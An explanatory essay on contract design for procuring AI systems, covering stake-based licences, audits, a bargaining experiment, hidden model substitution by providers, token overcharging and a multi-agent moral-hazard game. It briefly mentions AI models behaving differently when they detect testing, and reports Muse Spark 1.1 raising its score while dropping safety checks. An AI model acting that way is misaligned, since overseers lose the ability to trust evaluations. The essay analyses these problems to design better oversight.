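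For example, suppose the rating has to stay the same in more than 95% of gender-swapped pairs. Let h = 1 if it stays the same, h = 0 if it changes, and λ = 0.5. Each unchanged rating multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each changed one by 0.525. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a provider whose ratings change in 0.5% of pairs would typically reach the cap after about 130 pairs. If the ratings change in 11.7% of pairs, the expected stake shrinks by about 3.4% with each pair.

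Singh and colleagues ran three experiments, one of which simulated strategic mixing. The regulator prohibited three evidence distributions, and a provider mixed them in equal parts. A regulator who tested only against each distribution separately granted a profitable licence, while one who tested against all mixtures of the three did not.

The second experiment used a standard set of bird photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by using the background. The regulator wanted to keep out models that relied on this shortcut. A model trained to avoid it earned the maximum of 250, while an ordinary model earned less than its fee of 15. The difference came from the hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. This agrees with Blattner and colleagues' advice to test where the two sides' interests diverge.

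The third experiment simulated a limit of 0.6 on the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The regulator's estimate tended to overstate the gap, so the limit excluded violators but also some compliant providers. Providers began to enter only when their true gap was about 0.45 or lower.

These licences separate good systems from bad ones, but Singh and colleagues treat each provider's system as fixed, and encouraging effort requires more than separation. Suppose passing the earlier audit is worth 100 to the risk-neutral developer and entry costs 40. The developer then expects 90 − 36 − 40 = 14 from high effort and 30 − 40 = −10 from low effort, so it chooses high effort. But if it can prepare for the audit at no cost and pass with probability 0.8, it expects 80 − 40 = 40 from low effort, so it prepares instead.

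### Effort, behaviour and paperwork

Most of these schemes measure what a model does, while the contract is meant to pay for what the developer did. AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, which describes the tests they ran and the results. The card contains some evidence of both the model's behavior and the developer's actions, but the company chooses the tests and writes the card. Other arrangements give outsiders more evidence.

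| Source of evidence | What it mainly reveals | What a careless developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's system card | Paperwork, and behaviour on tests the developer chose | Leave out tests that went badly |
| An annual audit of whether the developer followed its own procedures | Paperwork | Write undemanding procedures and follow them |
| Outside tests of the finished model | Behaviour | Prepare for the tests |
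| Outside evaluators who work inside the company | Effort, if they can see the training, the failed tests and the decisions that followed | Keep the important decisions away from them |

A legal duty to undergo an annual audit could fall into either of the middle rows, depending on what the law requires the auditor to examine. An audit of procedures would not catch a well-meant fix that backfires, such as step-by-step reasoning, but a test of the model would. However, tests can be unreliable because AI models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

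Evaluators inside the company come closest to making effort observable. They could notice, for example, that engineers found the effect of age on DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings and shipped the model anyway. Their observations are not automatically verifiable, because confidentiality terms may prevent them from telling a customer or a court. If they can tell the hospital before the benefits come in, the hospital can renegotiate as Hermalin and Katz describe and pay a flat fee when the evaluators report high effort. This works only if the evaluators are independent. If the developer pays them and can replace them, they have a reason to report high effort whatever they saw, and their report is no better evidence than an audit that a careless developer can nearly always pass.

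## Two tests: people bargaining and a hidden language model

The contracts in the earlier sections work only if both sides calculate what is best for them and act on it. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, had students bargain over such contracts for real money to test whether people do this. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, studied AI companies' hidden choice of which language model to run for a paying customer, and calculated how much the customer would have to pay under a contract to control that choice.

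### Students bargaining over effort

Hoppe and Schmitz recruited 754 students at the University of Cologne and paired them anonymously, one as principal and one as agent, for a single transaction. The instructions called them A and B and described high effort as rolling a die. An agent who rolled paid 4, and the principal then earned 26 unless the die came up 1, in which case the principal earned 14. If the agent didn't roll, the principal earned 14. A pair could expect 20 in total with high effort and 14 with low effort. If they made no deal, each got 5.

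The two sides took turns making offers, and each round of bargaining cut the value of their earnings by 1%. This gave them roughly equal bargaining power, whereas in Yoo and Giannetti's model the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and participants earned €13.44 on average, including €5 for turning up.

The experiment had eight versions, which differed in whether effort was verifiable or hidden, whether pay could depend on the result, and whether the two sides could send each other messages. When pay could not depend on the result, only the principal learned the result.

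With hidden effort, the minimum bonus is 4/(5/6) = 4.8. If both sides are risk-neutral, they should agree on a contract that leads to high effort in every version except the two that combine hidden effort with fixed pay. The table shows how many of the 46 to 48 pairs in each version ended up with high effort.

| | No messages | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort verifiable, pay can depend on the result | 80.9% | 87.2% |
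| Effort hidden, pay can depend on the result | 60.9% | 80.9% |
| Effort verifiable, pay fixed | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Effort hidden, pay fixed | 6.4% | 39.6% |

In all eight versions, the most common effort level was the predicted one. Hoppe and Schmitz also derived twelve predictions about how total gains would compare between versions, eight of which held. Two of the four failures concern messages, which in theory shouldn't matter because they don't change anyone's payoffs. Another concerns the first two rows without messages, where hiding effort shouldn't have reduced total gains but lowered the average from 18.60 to 17.39. Hoppe and Schmitz call this difference significant, though its p-value of 0.0501 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The evidence that hiding effort made high effort less common is slightly stronger (p = 0.041).

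### Where the bargaining went wrong

The agents mostly responded to incentives as the theory predicts. With hidden effort, pay that could depend on the result, and no messages, 43 pairs reached a deal. In 32 of these deals the bonus was large enough to make high effort worthwhile, and 27 of those agents chose high effort. Of the 11 agents with too small a bonus, 10 chose low effort. Badly designed contracts therefore accounted for two-thirds of the low-effort choices, and the other third came from agents who chose low effort despite a large enough bonus.

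Messages helped with both problems. With messages, the bonus was large enough in 41 of 47 deals, and 38 of those 41 agents chose high effort. The most common contract paid the agent 15 after a good result and 9 after a bad one, which left each side with 11 or 5 after the cost of effort. Without messages, the most common contract paid 15 after a good result and 7 after a bad one. Hoppe and Schmitz think the principals were protecting themselves in case the agent didn't roll, since a payment of 7 would then split the 14 equally. Principals who could exchange messages had less need for this protection, because the agent could explain that rolling was in its own interest.

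Two assistants who did not know the research questions classified the messages. They found clarifying remarks in 75% of the conversations that came before high effort and 6% of the others. This doesn't prove that the remarks caused the effort, because pairs who understood the game better may have both explained it and played it well. The comparison between versions with and without messages is better evidence.

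The theory is most pessimistic when pay is fixed and effort is hidden, because an agent always gains 4 by not rolling. Only 3 of 47 pairs got high effort without messages, compared with 19 of 48 with messages. Pairs who could talk also agreed on higher pay, with 53% of their deals setting a wage of at least 10, compared with 23% for pairs who couldn't. At a wage of 14, 8 out of 9 agents rolled the die although they had no financial reason to. About two-thirds of the conversations that led to high effort contained a promise, compared with under 2% of the rest. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that agents feel guilty about breaking a promise, an explanation that Charness and Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 for a similar game with the wage fixed at 14.

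The principals weren't entirely risk-neutral either. When effort was verifiable but pay was fixed, the principal bore all the risk, and about a quarter of the pairs agreed on low effort. Those who agreed on high effort often set the wage at 12, below the 14 that would have split the expected gains equally. Hoppe and Schmitz read the difference as a risk premium for the principal. The principals were cautious with only a few euros at stake, so a small clinic might well be cautious about a large software contract.

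### How far this applies to buying AI

The students' situation was much simpler than a hospital's. They knew the odds, the cost of effort and the value of each result, and nobody could dispute what the result was. The good result, 26, also proved that the agent had made a high effort, because low effort never led to it. In Yoo and Giannetti's model, any result can follow either level of effort, so a good result is weaker evidence of effort and the right bonus is harder to find.

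A hospital has lawyers and more than an hour to think, which should help it avoid bonuses that are obviously too small. But it has to estimate the probabilities, which the students knew from a die. If a quarter of the students' deals had too small a bonus even with known odds, mistakes of this kind are probably common in AI contracts.

The effect of promises is the hardest result to apply to AI companies. A student who broke a promise let down one particular person. At an AI company, a salesperson may make the promise and engineers who never meet the customer have to keep it, so guilt probably matters less. Reputation may partly replace it. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, describe reputation as a store of information about past conduct that affects what later clients will pay. The experiment deliberately excluded reputation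 by keeping the students anonymous and having them meet only once. A vendor that wants the hospital to renew may therefore put in more effort under fixed pay than the students did, but only to prevent failures that the hospital would eventually notice.

### Which model is the provider running?

Customers usually pay a language model provider a fixed price per token, a short chunk of text. The provider runs the model on its own machines, so the customer sees only the text. Saig and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The provider could send some notes to a cheaper model and charge the same price. If a summary was poor, the company would probably blame the ordinary randomness of language models.

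Saig and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. They estimated that the electricity to generate a million tokens cost $0.64 with the largest model (70 billion parameters) and $0.18 with the smallest (7 billion). A provider that secretly switched from the largest to the smallest would save $0.46 per million tokens and lose no revenue. Like a flat fee, per-token pay fails because it doesn't vary with quality.

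Their alternative is to score each answer automatically and pay according to the score. For code, the score can be whether the program passes its tests. For conversation, another language model can assign the score. Pay can never fall below zero, as with the developer who has no money.

### A contract as a statistical test

Choosing what to pay for each score is closely related to testing which model produced the answer. Suppose the customer pays B if an answer passes a test and nothing if it fails. Let TP be the chance that an answer from the better model passes, and FP the chance that an answer from the cheaper model passes. If the better model costs c more to run, the minimum-bonus rule requires B to be at least c / (TP − FP).

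To keep B as small as possible, the customer needs the test with the largest TP − FP. That test passes every score that the better model gets more often than the cheaper one. TP − FP is then the sum of the differences in probability over those scores, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two distributions. So the smallest possible budget, meaning the most that the customer ever has to pay for one answer, is

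cost gap / statistical distance.

Any contract can be converted to this form. Dividing its payments by the largest one gives numbers between 0 and 1, which can serve as the chances that each score passes a test. In the running example, the distance is 0.4, so the formula gives the same minimum bonus of 90 as before.

A customer who wants the lowest average payment needs a different test, the one with the smallest FP/TP. The customer then pays only for the scores that are the strongest evidence of the better model, as in the case of the developer who has no money. The next example uses the three-result probabilities from the section on risk aversion, with the results treated as low, middle and top scores and a cost gap of 36.

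| What the customer pays for | TP | FP | Payment | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and top scores | 0.8 | 0.5 | 120 | 96 |
| Middle scores only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 180 | 54 |

The second contract is cheaper on average, but it pays nothing for a top score, so a sensible provider would spoil its best answers. If pay is not allowed to fall as the score rises, the first contract is the cheapest.

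When the provider has several cheaper models, one contract has to deter it from using any of them. The relevant distance is then between the target model's scores and the closest mixture of the cheaper models' scores.

The customer may also not know what each model costs to run. Saig and colleagues propose a cost-robust contract, which requires only an upper limit on the cost gap between the most and least expensive models. The contract sets payments as if every alternative were as cheap as the cheapest model, so it works for any true costs within that limit.

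### What the contracts would have cost

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three benchmarks. MBPP has 974 beginners' programming problems, HumanEval has 164 harder ones, and MT-Bench has 80 conversational prompts, whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Each contract was meant to get the provider to run the 70B model instead of the 7B or 13B version.

Not knowing the costs raised the payment by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. The payment had to be higher on MBPP than on HumanEval, even though MBPP's problems are easier, because the models' pass rates were closer together. If a customer's tasks are so easy that every model does well, the customer may have to pay a lot to be sure of getting the best one, and should ask whether it needs that model.

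For MT-Bench, they required that pay never fall as the score rises. The amounts are in dollars per million tokens.

| What the customer minimises | Costs known | Costs unknown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
| Largest payment (the budget) | 6.16 | 6.63 | 7.6% |
| Standard deviation of pay | 1.71 | 1.83 | 7% |

The paper reports a 1.7% increase in the budget, but its figures of 6.16 and 6.63 imply 7.6%. Even at 7.6%, the increase from not knowing the costs is modest.

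The increases of about 15% probably reflect electricity costs more than the benchmarks. A customer who knows the costs and mainly has to deter use of the 13B model needs to outweigh a saving of 0.64 − 0.24 = $0.40 per million tokens. A customer who doesn't know the costs has to assume a saving of about $0.46, which is roughly 15% more. If the 13B model had cost $0.54 to run, not knowing the costs could have multiplied the budget by as much as 4.6.

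The average payment of $4.82 is about seven and a half times the electricity cost of running the 70B model, because the scores barely distinguish that model from the smaller ones. Without the rule that pay must not fall as scores rise, the average drops to $0.92, but the largest payment is $73.40, which implies that the contract pays out for about one answer in 80. With only 80 prompts, such a contract probably fits chance patterns in the data.

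Saig and colleagues computed these contracts from benchmark results and assumed that the provider would respond rationally; nobody signed one. Their costs cover only electricity, and they had to use Llama 2's figure for the largest coding model. They acknowledge that real customers' prompts are far more varied than a benchmark's. A provider paid by GPT-4's scores would also have a reason to train a cheap model to score well with GPT-4, which would bring the score distributions closer together and make the contract fail.

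### Paying for a closer look

Scoring costs money too, especially when people do it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the customer run a cheap check first and then decide whether to pay for a better one. The hospital saved money in a similar way, by auditing only after certain results.

Their first example uses answers to 805 prompts from three OpenAI models, the best of which was GPT-4o. The cheap check is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one is a human comparison with another model's answer. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks, sends short answers for comparison, and pays $0.47 for those that win. The provider then runs GPT-4o, and the customer nets $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. That figure assumes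 that a winning answer is worth $2 and that answer lengths stay as they were in the data, although a provider could easily instruct a cheaper model to write shorter answers.

In the second example, coding agents fix reported bugs, and the customer runs two tests before deciding whether to run eight more. If tests are cheap, the customer should run the extra eight when both initial tests pass. If tests cost more, the customer should run them when both fail, and if tests are very expensive, never. Running the extra tests after two failures probably saves money because a good model seldom fails both initial tests.

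A second check can also cost as much as it is worth. Suppose good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1. If the first check reveals nothing and the second costs 1, the customer nets zero, even though good work would create a gain of 1 if effort were observable.

### Hidden models and hidden token budgets

Newer models can also spend more or fewer tokens reasoning before they answer, which gives the provider a second hidden choice. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a contract that gives the provider a share α of the value of the output. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x but levels off:

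q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the model's best possible accuracy and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the provider starts to use a model only when its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that point, the provider chooses the number of tokens that brings accuracy to M(1 − τ/α).

In an invented example, the cheap model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, and the better one has M = 90 and τ = 0.09. The provider prefers the cheap model until its share reaches about 41.6%, and then switches.

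| Provider's share | Model | Accuracy | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48 | 38.4 |
| 30% | Cheap | 52 | 36.4 |
| 30%, if the contract can name the model | Better | 63 | 44.1 |
| 42% | Better | 70.7 | 41.0 |

If the contract could specify the model, the customer would offer 30%. Because it can't, the customer has to offer about 42% to keep the provider from substituting the cheap model, and keeps 41.0 instead of 44.1. Offering 30% would leave the customer worse off than offering 20%, because the provider would run the cheap model either way. Small increases in pay can therefore be wasted if they don't change which model the provider runs.

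Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then had simple learning algorithms play the customer and the provider, and both ended up close to the theoretical solution. The two sides could therefore find the contract by trial and error, at least in a simulation where the curves describe the models well.

### Counting the tokens

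Per-token prices also give the provider a reason to inflate the bill. Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider can gain by making answers longer than necessary. It can also overstate the number of tokens in an answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, but the customer sees only the word and cannot check the count. The paper proposes charging by the character, which the customer can count.

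*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the per-token price and adds an independent auditor. The auditor uses the model's next-token probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text. It compares this estimate with the provider's reports, one at a time, until the evidence is strong enough. Both remedies deal with false token counts. Charging by the character would not stop a provider from running a cheaper model, because the customer would still pay the same price per character.

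### Effort that helps somebody else

Neither the students' bargaining nor the Llama contracts measured ethical effort. A student who rolled the die increased the earnings of the person paying. The Llama scores reflect whether code works or whether GPT-4 rates an answer highly. A provider could run the promised 70B model without testing it for gender bias.

The budget formula would also apply to an ethical score. In Young and Matthews's tests, swapping the patient's gender changed Gemini-3-Flash's rating in 11.7% of pairs before the repair and 0.5% after it. With a single pair, the statistical distance between the repaired and unrepaired models' results is only 0.112, so a repair that costs 36 would need a payment of 36/0.112, or about 321. With 50 independent pairs, the hospital could pay about 38 if no more than one rating changes. A repaired model would pass that test 97% of the time and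 an unrepaired one less than 2% of the time. These figures for payments and pass rates are calculated, and no experiment has shown how developers would respond to such a contract.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), language models played a game in which an agent could keep a small reward or pay to find out which option was unsafe for another agent. In one version, Malenfant varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent that paid for the check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always checked when it gained by doing so and almost never when it lost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where it lost by checking, and Fable 5 in 98%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Some models therefore make an effort for others without being paid for it, at least in a text game. This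 is little evidence of whether the companies that build them would do the same.

Another of Malenfant's results shows a risk of paying for outcomes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 revised its own instructions over many rounds, guided by its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid for the safety check fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was usually the unsafe one, so it could avoid the danger without checking. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.
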